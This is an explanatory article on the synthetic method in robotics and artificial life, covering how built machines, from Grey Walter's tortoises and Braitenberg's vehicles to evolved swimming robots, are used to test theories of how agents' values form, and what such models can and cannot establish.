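# Building robots and artificial agents to study how values form

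## Building machines to test ideas about minds

Researchers who use the synthetic method test theories of behaviour and mind by building machines. A researcher with a theory of how animals find food, or of why they help one another, builds a machine that embodies the theory, runs it, and compares what it does with the behaviour the theory is meant to explain. The machine can be a physical robot or a population of simulated creatures. Damiano and Fleres, in *Systemic Synthetic Modelling*, call the principle "understanding by building" and find it in fields from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) to synthetic biology. Much of the work belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution and foraging in software or machines. Some belongs to evolutionary robotics, which produces robot controllers by repeated selection, copying and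 random variation.

Some researchers build machines to study where an agent's values come from. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes over others, and it shows either in the agent's choices across many situations or in the mechanism that produces those choices. The origins of values are hard to trace in a grown animal or person because ancestry, bodily needs, experience and social contact have shaped them together. Researchers who build an agent can rerun its history with one of these influences removed, which is impossible with an animal or person. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) quotes a similar argument about evolution that John Maynard Smith made in 1992. He argued that biologists have only one evolving system to study and cannot wait for interstellar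 flight to provide another, so anyone who wants general laws of evolution has to look at artificial systems.

### From Hull's circuits to Craik's models

Scientists usually study behaviour analytically, by isolating one factor after another in an existing creature to work out which of them control what it does. *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006) contrasts this with the synthetic approach, in which scientists build a complex model and experiment on that instead. In the first half of the twentieth century, technical and ethical obstacles largely kept scientists from studying working brains analytically. Physiologists therefore studied a few cells at a time or the anatomy of dead brains, while behaviourist psychologists ignored what happened inside the head.

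Winfield credits the term "synthetic method" to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who used it for testing behavioural theories with machine models. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) traces the idea to somewhat earlier work by the American psychologist Clark Hull, who in 1929 described, with the chemist H. D. Baernstein, a circuit that imitated Pavlov's conditioned reflex. Push buttons stood for stimuli and a lamp for the response. At first, the "food" button lit the lamp and the "bell" button did not. If the experimenter held down the bell button for a couple of seconds and then pressed the food button, current heated a tube of toluene, and the expanding liquid pushed mercury up to a contact. For some time afterwards, the bell button lit the lamp by itself.

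The circuit's behaviour also could not settle which theory it supported, a problem that has affected the method ever since. Hull was interested in redintegration, in which an animal that has learned to respond to several stimuli together later responds to any one of them alone. His circuit seemed to reproduce this effect. But Cordeschi points out that the second stimulus button would have lit the lamp even if the training had left it out, which fits a different principle of Pavlov's, the spread of a response to stimuli outside the training.

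Thomas Ross, an electrical engineer who followed Hull, wrote of "this synthetic method" in 1935, before Craik did. That year he and the psychologist Stevenson Smith completed a three-wheeled machine that ran a maze of twelve Y-shaped junctions, each with one blind turn. On its first run it entered every blind path and backed out, while a rotating disk recorded the outcome at each junction as a raised or lowered tab. On its second run it made no mistakes. Ross wrote in 1938 that such a machine demonstrates that a machine can perform in that way, but not that only this sort of machine can, since quite different mechanisms often produce the same result. Such a demonstration is now called a sufficiency result, because it establishes that a mechanism can produce a behaviour but leaves open whether animals, people or any other agents use it.

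Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations of different frequencies as tides do. He complained that earlier writers had asserted mechanistic theories of life instead of treating them as hypotheses and following them until they found "exactly how and where" the theories broke down. He also granted that every working model must break down somewhere because it differs from its original. A failure can therefore mean that the theory is wrong or only that the model is made of different material, and the criteria for judging a built model have to distinguish the two.

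### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built the most famous early machines of this kind. The idea of a goal-seeking machine went back to a wartime conversation with Craik, who had come to Walter for help analysing the aiming errors of air gunners. Walter wanted to test the hypothesis that a brain's powers may depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they are connected.

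Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* recounts how Walter worked out the smallest case on paper, a brain with two elements, A and B. It has seven possible modes: neither element is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. Walter calculated that a thousand elements would allow about 10<sup>300,000</sup> patterns of connection. He added that an observer could tell the four unconnected modes apart by watching, but could identify the three in which one element drives another only by interfering with the system.

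Walter then built two robots, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949, and showed them to the press in December 1949. Each had three wheels under a shell. The front wheel did both the driving and the steering, and a photoelectric cell turned with it, so that the robot always "looked" where it was heading. Two vacuum tubes amplified the signal from the cell, and each tube worked a relay that switched the motors. Four patterns of behaviour followed:

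- In the dark the steering motor ran continuously while the driving motor ran at half speed, and the robot looped across the floor, scanning as it went.
- A moderate light, amplified by both tubes, stopped the steering and put the drive at full speed. The robot ran towards the light, lost sight of it because its aim was slightly off, scanned again, and set off on a better line.
- A bright light was strong enough after one tube to start the steering again, so the robot veered off. Brightness grows with the inverse square of distance (a lamp at two feet looks four times as bright as at four feet), so a robot close to a lamp ended up circling it.
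- A knock on the shell connected the output of the tubes back to their input and turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The robot butted, turned and recoiled about once a second until it was clear, and while this lasted it did not respond to light at all.

Walter set three conditions for a legitimate model of a mysterious process. The scientist must already know several features of the process. The model must contain the fewest working parts that reproduce those features. It must also reproduce other features, either as predictions or as unexpected combinations. The third condition matters most scientifically, because a machine that reproduces only what its builder designed into it tests very little.

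Walter's best candidate for behavior that met this standard arose by accident. He had fitted a small lamp to show when the steering motor was running, and the lamp went out whenever the photocell found a light. In front of a mirror, the robot detected its own lamp, switched it off, lost the light and switched the lamp on again, so that it flickered and jigged in a way that he compared to self-recognition. Holland checked such claims against photographs from the institute's archive, in which candles on the robots' backs trace their paths. In the photograph that probably shows the mirror dance, the candle outshines the lamp, and the track looks more like that of a robot alternately approaching the reflected flame and bumping into the glass. The photograph therefore doesn't document the dance, though it may well have happened.

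The hypothesis about connections fared better, within limits. Walter's test could have failed, because two elements might have produced only a pair of reflexes. Instead, they produced varied behavior. This showed that simple circuits can be enough to produce such behavior, but it left open how real brains work.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a short book of thought experiments about fourteen kinds of machine, each more complex than the last. Shalizi notes in a review of the book that engineers had built some very similar devices as early as the 1940s and 1950s. The simplest interesting vehicle has two light sensors at the front, left and right, and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. The sensor nearer to a light gives the larger signal, according to teaching notes from the University of Worcester, so the vehicle's behavior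 depends on which sensor is wired to which motor.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of a vehicle and to its left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.5. Each wheel's speed is 10 centimetres per second multiplied by the reading its motor receives. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the left wheel runs at 8 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 5, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the speeds swap and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. The rate of turn is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. With wheels 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns at 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, per second in either case.

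Braitenberg next made the wires inhibitory, so that more light slows the wheel. If each wheel runs at 10 centimetres per second in the dark and loses speed in proportion to the reading it receives, the same lamp gives speeds of 2 and 5. The four possible wirings each produce a different character.

| Wiring | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn | Near the lamp | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
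| Same side, excitatory (vehicle 2a) | 8 | 5 | Away | Speeds up | Coward |
| Crossed, excitatory (vehicle 2b) | 5 | 8 | Towards | Speeds up | Aggressive |
| Same side, inhibitory (vehicle 3a) | 2 | 5 | Towards | Slows, then stops | Loves |
| Crossed, inhibitory (vehicle 3b) | 5 | 2 | Away | Slows, then leaves | Explorer |

The labels "fear" and "aggression" come from watching how the vehicles move. Vehicle 2a speeds up near a lamp, turns away from it, and slows down once it reaches the dark, roughly as a frightened animal does. Vehicle 2b turns towards the lamp, and both its sensor readings rise as it approaches, so it hits the lamp at its highest speed. The labels describe these movements compactly and predict them well for ordinary purposes, but they also suggest an inner state that the machine lacks. If the lamp is directly ahead of vehicle 2a, both sensors give the same reading, both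 wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle may drive straight into the lamp. Braitenberg knew that he was teasing his readers. In a passage reproduced in lecture notes from the University of Sussex, he reminds them that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves."

He drew a general lesson, the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easier to invent a mechanism and watch what it does than to work out a mechanism from its behaviour. The law contains two claims, both in a passage quoted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007). The first is logical: nobody can determine a hidden mechanism from behaviour alone, because many mechanisms behave identically. Walter's two-element brain had already illustrated this. His photographs do too, since Holland could not tell from them whether a tortoise had broken off its run at a lamp because the light was too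 bright or because it had lost sight of it. The second claim is psychological: people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity.

Some evidence for Braitenberg's psychological claim comes from a classroom demonstration. *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up* (Motz, Goldstein and Smith, 2012) describes showing an introductory psychology class of 25 a small Lego robot that sought light and avoided obstacles. The students called it "afraid" of the dark, "frustrated", "confused" and "happy", although it ran on three simple rules linking sensors to motors. The demonstration had no comparison group, and the teachers had given the robot two large eyes solely to make it look more like a creature.

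Vehicle 3c is the one relevant to values. It has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. According to Ferworn's (2017) lecture slides, it destroys light bulbs, avoids heat, stays where oxygen and organic matter are plentiful and moves on when they run low. Braitenberg wrote that a reader "cannot help admitting" that such a vehicle has a system of values.

This vehicle can be said to have values, whereas vehicle 2a had only a fear, because its signals combine at the motors, where one taste is weighed against another. Suppose light signals reach the motors through crossed excitatory wires, heat signals reach them through same-side excitatory wires, and a warm lamp is on the left. The light readings are again 0.8 and 0.5, and the heat readings are 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right. The left wheel receives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and the right wheel 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2,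 so the vehicle turns left and attacks the lamp. If the lamp is hotter, with heat readings of 0.9 and 0.5, the totals become 1.4 and 1.3, and the vehicle turns away. The wiring fixes how much heat counts against light, and that weighting governs the vehicle's choices wherever it goes.

By the definition given earlier, this is a value, though a very minimal one. But the vehicle can't show where values come from, because Braitenberg chose every wire. Explaining that requires a process that sets the wiring without a designer choosing each taste, and Braitenberg's later vehicles include such processes. According to a summary from Sarah Lawrence College, vehicle 6 introduces evolution, and the vehicles after it introduce learning.

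### Six terms and a foraging robot

When evolution or learning sets a robot's wiring, "what the robot wants" can mean several different things. The contest that ended Motz and colleagues' two-week robotics project can help distinguish them. Teams of students built Lego robots to forage for ping-pong balls in a walled arena with a spotlight at one end. Each robot began a ten-minute trial with 10 points. It gained a point for each ball it touched and another for each second it stayed in contact, and it lost two points whenever it got stuck. A robot with no points left counted as starved. A robot that touched 6 balls, held them for a total of 20 seconds and got stuck 4 times would have finished with 10 + 6 + 20 − 8 = 28 points.

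Now suppose experimenters copy the designs of the highest-scoring robots, with small random changes, into the next round. The score is then a *fitness function*, the measure used to choose which agents are copied into the next generation. The experimenters record it, and the robots don't need access to it.

A *reward function* is the signal from which an individual agent learns during its lifetime or training. For example, a switch in the robot's scoop might send +1 to its learning program whenever a ball presses on it. This reward only partly matches fitness because it ignores the penalty for getting stuck, so a robot could collect plenty of reward and still have low fitness. An experimenter can write the reward function by hand or let selection shape it over generations.

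A *value function* is the agent's learned prediction of future reward, and despite its name it is a forecast and not a set of values. In the standard form, the value of a situation *s* is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, E stands for the average over what may happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a place from which the robot will touch a single ball at the next step has a value of 1, and a place from which it will do so at the third step has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The robot can get these forecasts wrong and correct them by experience. The reward function is what the forecasts are about.

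The *policy* is the mapping from what the agent senses to what it does. For example, "if the left sensor reads higher, turn left" is a line of a policy. Of the items on this list so far, Braitenberg's vehicles 2a to 3c and Walter's two original tortoises have only policies, since they neither learn nor reproduce. A robot's behavior also depends on how its body is built. All the student teams used the same program, yet some robots ran for most of a trial without help and others needed constant rescue, because the students had put the wheels and sensors in different places.

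A *goal* is an outcome that behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change, so finding one takes an experiment. If the balls always lie under the spotlight during training, a robot that learns to drive there might have either the balls or the light as its goal, and its behaviour would look the same. An experimenter can distinguish the two by moving the balls to the dark end. If the robot still drives to the spotlight, its goal was the light, which could not have been inferred from the reward or the fitness function because both were based on balls.

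A *value* is broader and more durable than a goal. If the robot skips a nearby ball beside a box to go for a farther one in the open, and does this in many arenas, it has a disposition to prefer not getting stuck wherever that choice arises.

### Four accounts of where values come from

The later experiments draw on four accounts of how values form. In the first, values are the regulation of bodily needs. An agent favours whatever reduces its homeostatic drives, which are the gaps between internal quantities, such as energy, and the levels it works to maintain. In the second, evolution fixes what an agent finds rewarding, because individuals with other tastes left fewer descendants. In the third, an agent learns its values individually, coming to favour what its own experience has tied to reward. In the fourth, an agent acquires values socially, by living among others who help, copy, punish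 or deceive.

The bodily account also has an early machine, the Homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948 from four connected electrical units. Each unit had a needle that had to stay near the centre of a trough. Whenever a needle strayed, its unit kept switching to other resistances from a randomised set until the needle settled. In one test that Asaro describes, Ashby reversed the current through a unit. The needle lost its balance, and after a short search the unit found a new setting that restored it. The machine found its own way to stay in balance, but Ashby had chosen balance as its goal.

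Hull's theory combines these accounts. It holds that when an animal tries various responses, the one that ends in food grows stronger because food reduces a need. The animal therefore learns what to go after, based on what its body counts as success.

Different explanations of where a value comes from predict different results when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose a foraging robot reliably drives to a lamp. If the lamp matters because the robot recharges there, the attraction should fade when its battery is full. If selection built the attraction in, a new copy of the robot should head for lamps even in a world where it has never benefited from them. If the robot learned the attraction, two copies with different histories should respond differently to lamps. If the attraction came from the group, changing the robot's companions should change it.

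## What a built model can and cannot establish

An experimenter can carry out all of those interventions on a robot, and the results hold for that robot. Extending them to an animal or a person requires an inference, and researchers have argued for decades about when that inference is sound.

*Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* (Datteri, Chaminade and Romano, 2022) illustrates the inference with a robot bat from 2019. Its builders hypothesized that bats avoid obstacles by sweeping their sonar and comparing the loudness of the echoes at their two ears. The robot did this but located obstacles poorly, so the builders rejected the hypothesis in that form.

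A failure like this counts against a theory, but Craik's warning applies, since the robot may have failed because it differs from a bat in some other way. Experimenters can reduce that doubt by testing the robot in conditions as close as possible to the animal's. One theory held that lobsters track a smell by comparing its strength at their two antennules from moment to moment. Grasso and colleagues put a robot that followed this rule into the flow tank they used for real lobsters. The rule failed there, and a poor simulation of the water could not explain the failure because the water was real. Successes are harder to interpret than failures, and most of the dispute is about them.

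### Webb's seven dimensions

The lobster case comes from *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001), which gives the standard framework for describing such models. Barbara Webb builds robots that model insects, and her best-known subject is how crickets find one another by song.

A cricket's two ears share an air tube that runs through its body. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, through the opposite ear, from inside. The eardrum moves according to the difference between the two pressures. Suppose sound takes 0.05 milliseconds to travel around the body from one ear to the other and another 0.05 to come back through the tube. A cricket on the left sings at 5,000 hertz, so each cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds. At the left ear, the inside sound arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the outside sound. That is half a cycle, so high pressure outside coincides with low pressure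 inside and the eardrum moves strongly. At the right ear, the two sounds arrive together and cancel. The difference between the ears gives the direction of the singer. At 10,000 hertz, the delay at the left ear is a whole cycle, so neither eardrum moves and the listening cricket cannot tell the direction.

In 1997 Lund and colleagues copied this ear in a robot. The ear alone made the robot respond only to songs at the pitch of the cricket's own species. The table describes the cricket robots along Webb's seven dimensions.

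| Dimension | Question | Cricket robots |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model test a hypothesis about a real animal? | Yes, about how crickets find a singer |
| Level | What are its smallest units? | Ears and, in a later robot, four neurons |
| Generality | How many real systems does it represent? | Few, because the ear is peculiar to crickets |
| Abstraction | How much of the animal does it leave out? | Most of the machinery of movement |
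| Structural accuracy | Do its mechanisms work as the animal's do? | The ears do, the means of moving does not |
| Performance match | Does it behave as the animal does? | It responds to the right pitch and ignores others |
| Medium | What is it made of? | Hardware that receives real sound |

Webb wants builders to state where their model stands on each dimension and why, though she doesn't use the dimensions to rank models. She wants this because people often assume that a position on one dimension settles another. Many writers on artificial life, for instance, assume that an abstract model is also general. Webb replies that the electrical properties of nerve membranes are very general across animals but not especially abstract, while logical reasoning is abstract but rare in nature. A more detailed model isn't necessarily more accurate either. She cites the ecologist Richard Levins, who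 preferred a single variable for "nutrients" to separate variables for nitrogen and oxygen if the more detailed model left out every other nutrient.

Models also vary widely in how well their performance matches the animal's. The builders of one robot moth reported that its overall behaviour looked quite similar to a real moth's. Harrison and Koch, by contrast, put a chip modelled on the fly's visual system into a flight simulator made for real flies and repeated an experiment biologists had done on the insects. Processing delays made the chip's output wobble briefly, as the fly's does.

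Some of Webb's critics wanted a stricter standard. *Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), a commentary on her paper, argues that every variable and mechanism in a model must have a real counterpart, down to coordinated muscle signals. The cricket robots would fail that test, but the finding about pitch depends on their ears and would still hold if they had different legs. A missing part matters when it could have changed the result. Webb's reply, *Robots can be (good) models* (2002), reports that the commentators generally supported robot models, with the caveat that other methods may sometimes be more useful.

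### Models that evolve

Webb had single robots in mind when she proposed her dimensions. Winfield applied them to evolutionary robotics and found that they left out much of what a reader needs to know. One of his cases is a study in which John Long and colleagues tested the hypothesis that vertebrae evolved because they stiffened the body and improved swimming.

Long's team built three swimming robots called Tadros, modelled on tadpoles. Each had one light sensor, a flapping tail and a controller that converted the measured brightness into a turning angle for the tail. The robots competed to reach a light in a water tank and circle it. They earned fitness for arriving quickly, circling closely, swimming fast and wobbling little. Each robot's artificial genome held two numbers, the tail's length and its material's resistance to bending, which together determined the tail's stiffness. After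 each round, the team selected among the genomes, recombined and mutated them, and made the next generation's tails by hand from gelatine cylinders joined with flexible glue.

Winfield proposed eight further dimensions for studies like this:

- The number of separate gene pools. Long's study had one.
- The size of the population, here three.
- The number of generations, here ten.
- The mapping from genome to robot. Here it was direct, with each number setting one property of the tail.
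- Whether the brain, the body or both evolve. Only the tail did.
- The fitness function.
- The strategy for selecting parents.
- Whether individuals also develop or learn during their lives. The Tadros did not.

As these entries show, the builder of an evolved robot chooses what can vary and what counts as success, even though the robot can look like something nobody designed. Winfield therefore compares the method to animal husbandry. It models the artificial selection that farmers practise, not natural selection, which has no breeder to set a criterion. He also points out that an experimenter has to design the first generation by hand, and that a small population cannot evolve far from it in a few generations. Long's robots started with a backbone of sorts, so they could model how a better backbone evolved but not how the first one did.

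### The case for building

Building a model forces a theorist to be specific. John Maynard Smith complained that biologists often assert that a mechanism will produce some result when it won't. In *The View From Elsewhere* (Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, 2002), a workshop report on artificial life, the philosopher Mark Bedau similarly argues that purely verbal theories tend to sound plausible until someone tries to make them concrete enough to simulate. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) draws on Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi to list four benefits of robot models. First, a theory has to be explicit and complete before it can run in a robot. Second, the builder can see whether the theory produces the behaviour at all, which often takes several attempts. Third, the robot may do unexpected things that suggest new experiments. Fourth, the builder can read and alter every internal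 variable, including in ways that would be unethical with a living subject.

The theory that animals eat because they are hungry does not specify how fast energy falls, at what level the search for food begins, or how much danger is acceptable for a meal. Anyone who builds a robot to run the theory must decide all three. These decisions make the theory more precise, but as Webb observes, every working simulation contains elements that its builder added only to make it run, and a result may depend on one of them.

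Another argument for building is that taking a system apart sometimes fails to explain it. Barandiaran makes this case in *Complexity and evolutionary simulation models in cognitive science* (2003). In an engine, a valve controls the flow of oil by changing the size of a gap, and an engineer can discover this by examining the valve. This method fails when parts affect one another strongly, or when a behaviour depends on a loop between the agent and its surroundings. Webb describes a robot modelled on the fly that steers by the motion of images across its eye. It slows down in cluttered places, although it never calculates a distance. Dismantling it would not reveal a component dedicated to slowing it, but a builder who assembles it and varies the clutter can see what makes it slow down.

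Building models also lets researchers rerun evolution with one thing changed. Winfield describes a study in which Clune and colleagues evolved simulated neural networks to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selecting for accuracy alone produced tangled networks that adapted slowly to new tasks, while also selecting for fewer connections produced networks made of separate modules, which adapted faster. The fossil record cannot provide this kind of comparison, which can be used to test theories about values. If a preference evolved under a particular pressure, it should be weaker or absent where that pressure is missing.

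### What a success leaves open

In 1938, Ross raised the classic objection that a working machine shows that a mechanism is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Sufficiency results can still do more than he allowed, because according to some theories a particular mechanism is necessary, and a single machine that works without it refutes that claim.

When people trace curves, their hands slow down in the bends according to a regular formula, the two-thirds power law. Some researchers took this to mean that the nervous system applies the law explicitly. Schaal and Sternad had a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom make similar movements, giving each joint a simple wave-like target and no instruction about bends. Webb reports that the arm followed the law closely for small patterns and departed from it for large ones, as people did. The experiment shows that the regularity needs no special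 rule in the brain, which removes the main reason for supposing there is one, though it can't prove that human arms work the way the robot's does. Plutynski, in *Modeling Evolution in Theory and Practice*, finds the same range of uses in evolutionary biology, where models serve as plausibility arguments, existence proofs and refutations.

Ablation can show that a component is necessary, but only in the machine tested. If a robot stops helping its neighbours when its builder removes a component, that robot needed the component to help, though an animal might help without it.

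Ross also noted that different mechanisms can produce the same result, as robots modelled on desert ants illustrate. According to one theory, ants use landmarks to find their way home by storing a panoramic snapshot of the scene and moving to reduce the mismatch between it and what they see. Researchers implemented this on a robot in the Sahara, with the same black cylinders that biologists had used with the ants, and the robot found its way home. They then replaced the snapshot with a single stored direction, averaged over all the landmarks, and the robot returned home in the same way. An ant's successful return therefore can't show which of the two it stores.

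Webb thinks a behavioural match can support a hypothesis about mechanism, to the extent that a different cause would be unlikely to produce the same behaviour. She disagrees with philosophers who conclude that a match can never do so, and notes that modellers sometimes express her point using Bayes' theorem. Suppose a researcher considers mechanisms A and B equally likely at first and builds a robot for each. Robot A shows the animal's behaviour in 90 per cent of runs and robot B in 60 per cent. If the robots are fair models, seeing the animal behave this way raises the probability of A from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent. If robot B had shown the behaviour in only 10 per cent of runs, the probability would have risen to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent. Robot A's success rate is the same in both cases, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how often the rival mechanism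 produces the behaviour. A study that builds only the favoured mechanism does not measure this.

Builders can also build the result they expect into a model without noticing. Anil Seth, writing in Wheeler and colleagues' report, relays an ecologist's worry that builders can get whatever result they want from a simulation with many adjustable settings. Adjusting a model until its output resembles the data shows that the settings are flexible, but not that the model is correct. Webb adds that such tuning can conceal serious errors in a model's equations, and that translating a robot's movements into terms comparable with an animal's gives builders another chance to adjust the results until they fit. The remedy is to fix the settings first and then test the model on something that wasn't used to choose them, which is close to Walter's third condition.

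Seth Bullock, another contributor to the workshop report, warns that some audiences project extra reality onto a simple simulation and think its point is the superficial likeness between its agents and real organisms. Braitenberg's vehicles are easy to misread this way. The danger is greatest in studies of values, where it is easy to use words such as "altruist" or "liar" that imply a motive. A researcher can guard against it by defining the behaviour in measurable terms before the run, for example as energy given away per encounter, and by checking whether a simpler rule would produce the same measurements.

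### Opaque thought experiments

A simulation can be as hard to understand as the thing it models. Barandiaran describes the kind of network that researchers often evolve as a robot's controller. The activity *y* of each neuron *i* changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ + Iᵢ,

where τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron responds, zⱼ is the output of neuron *j*, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and Iᵢ is the input from the sensors. The output zⱼ also depends on a bias, which sets how easily neuron *j* becomes active. Every neuron connects to every other and to itself. A network of ten neurons therefore has 100 connection strengths, 10 response times and 10 biases, or 120 numbers before counting any for the sensors. An evolutionary process sets them all, and the researcher may have a robot that works and no idea why.

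Bullock, in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, explains this with Braitenberg's law that invention is easier than analysis. A modeller who uses equations comes to understand the model while building it. A mathematician who shows that a strategy is stable whenever *a* is less than *b* knows what the result means because she defined both quantities. A simulation of the same situation produces only individual cases. If *a* and *b* each take whole-number values from 1 to 10, the strategy survives in 45 of the 100 combinations, and someone still has to notice that these are the ones in which *a* is less than *b*.

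A simulation shows what follows from the assumptions built into it, but some researchers treat simulations as artificial worlds and collect data from them as if from nature. Bullock takes an example from John Casti, who suggested replaying a Super Bowl many times in a football video game to find out whether the result was a fluke. The replays would depend on the programmers' assumptions about the two teams, and running more of them would not correct any wrong assumptions.

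Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Bullock proposed a more modest role for simulations in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (2000). In an ordinary thought experiment, a scientist imagines a situation and works out what would happen, and a reader can see how the conclusion follows from the premises. In a simulation the conclusion also follows from the premises, but not in an obvious way, so researchers can be surprised by what their own assumptions imply. On this view, a researcher who gets an interesting result must then experiment on the simulation to find out which assumptions produced it, and take that explanation back to the theory.

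Michael Wheeler, a philosopher, objects in the workshop report that thought experiments take place in the imagination and simulations don't. He argues that if providing insight into possible worlds were enough, many ordinary mathematical models in biology would also count as thought experiments, and a useful distinction would be lost. He prefers to see simulations as close relatives of those models, without some of their unrealistic assumptions, such as infinite populations. Philosophers still disagree about the comparison. El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, cite an argument that simulations and thought experiments can sometimes serve the same purpose without giving the same grounds for belief. The label matters little for judging experiments on values, because on Wheeler's view too, a simulation's output is a consequence of its assumptions.

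Physical robots are a partial exception. Nobody has to write friction or turbulence into a real robot's world, so its behaviour can show that its builder's beliefs about physics are wrong, as well as what those beliefs imply. This helps a lot in studying swimming, but only a little with most questions about values. If a robot collects coloured blocks that stand for food, the blocks are real, but somebody still chose the number that sets how much they matter to the robot.

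### Which real system?

Many studies in this field build agents that forage, mate or fight much as animals do, but model no particular animal. Webb doubts that such invented creatures can teach biologists much. Unless a researcher shows that the findings apply to some real species, she writes, the problem may be "biological" only in its vocabulary. William Bechtel agrees with her in *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*. He holds that anyone who models an invented mechanism when some facts about the actual one are available gives up their better resource. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, replies that modelling one species closely is only one of several ways to make a model relevant, and that a model can be relevant even if it deliberately differs from real animals.

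Both positions have some force, depending on the claim. Clune's networks don't represent any animal, and they don't need to in order to show that penalizing connections can produce modules. Showing that modules arose this way in the brains of mammals would require evidence from mammals. Bullock adds that a model's reliability depends on how well established its underlying theory is. A program that works out whether a rug will fit in a room is so reliable that people call it a calculation. A program that predicts whether the owners will like the rug there is much less reliable, because there is no agreed theory of taste. Models of how values form are like the second program. They can expose contradictions in a theory or suggest experiments that would distinguish between two theories, but their predictions about real agents deserve little trust until someone checks them.

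Datteri and colleagues distinguish the "classical" studies described so far, in which the robot stands in for the animal under study, from "interactive" ones, in which the robot is a stimulus used to study a living subject. In interactive studies, neuroscientists record how people respond to humanoid robots, and biologists introduce robotic animals into groups of real ones. The experimenters don't ask whether the robot behaves like an animal, and some of the robots aren't models of any living thing.

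If a robot begs volunteers not to switch it off and many of them hesitate, the experiment reveals something about the volunteers' values but nothing about the robot's. A researcher who wants to use the result to draw conclusions about how people treat one another also has to justify generalizing from reactions to a robot, an inference that classical studies avoid.

### Five questions for a built model

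These arguments suggest five questions to put to any experiment with built agents:

1. Which rival theory could have lost?
2. What did the builders put in?
3. What did they vary, and what did they hold constant?
4. With what did they compare the result?
5. Which real system does the result concern?

Long's team used swimming robots to test the hypothesis that vertebrae evolved because a stiffer body swims better. The experiment could have shown that stiffness makes no difference to swimming or hinders it. For example, the softer tails might have outperformed the stiffer ones. The team instead found evidence that greater stiffness increases thrust and steady swimming speed. The experiment could not have shown that vertebrae evolved for a different reason, such as protecting the nerve cord, because nothing in the tank rewarded protection.

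The builders rewarded good swimming by including speed in the fitness function, so a rise in speed over the generations would be no surprise. The finding is the link between speed and stiffness, because the water, not the builders, determined it. The builders assumed from the start, rather than found, that early vertebrates were under pressure to swim faster.

The tails varied in length and material. Both affect stiffness, but a longer tail is also a bigger paddle, so differences in length alone could not isolate the effect of stiffness. With only three robots, the tails could also change by chance. If each newcomer in a population of three copies one randomly chosen parent, a useless variant carried by one individual has a one-in-three chance of eventually taking over. A change in the average tail over ten generations is therefore weak evidence of selection unless the experimenters also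 breed a line at random for comparison. This kind of chance has less effect on the measured relation between stiffness and swimming.

Winfield rates the performance match as good because the results supported the classical hypothesis. But Webb's dimension requires comparing the model's behaviour with the target's, and the target here is a group of extinct animals that nobody has seen swim. The experiment compared tails with one another and found the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, which is useful evidence about the mechanics of tails.

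The real system that the robots represent is therefore narrower than the hypothesis suggests. The robots swam in real water, so the result plausibly extends to other small bodies driven by a flapping tail, including early vertebrates, but not to the history of those animals. Long's team acknowledged that their formulation avoids the central evolutionary question of under what ecological and selective conditions vertebrae might evolve.

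## Robots with needs and emotions

Long's swimming robots only had to reach a light. An animal has several needs that it can seldom meet at the same time, and its choices between them show what it values. In "The Design of a Fungus-Eater", the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda asked what a machine would need in order to make such choices. The *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* lists the paper under August 1961, and a journal version followed in 1962.

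Toda imagined a robot alone on a distant planet, where it mines uranium ore and lives on a wild fungus. Everything it does uses energy. Suppose it has 10 units of energy and each step uses one. The ore is 6 steps to the north and the fungus is 3 steps to the south. If the robot goes to the ore first, it arrives with 4 units left and the fungus 9 steps away, so it collects one load and then runs out of energy on the way to the fungus. If it eats first, and a meal fills it to 20 units, it can walk the 9 steps to the ore and the 9 steps back with 2 units left, and it can repeat the trip for as long as the fungus grows.

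On a real planet, the robot would know little about its surroundings, and a danger might arrive before it had finished calculating. Toda concluded that such a robot would need something like emotion to set its priorities in time. He later developed this idea into an "urge theory" in his 1982 book *Man, Robot and Society*.

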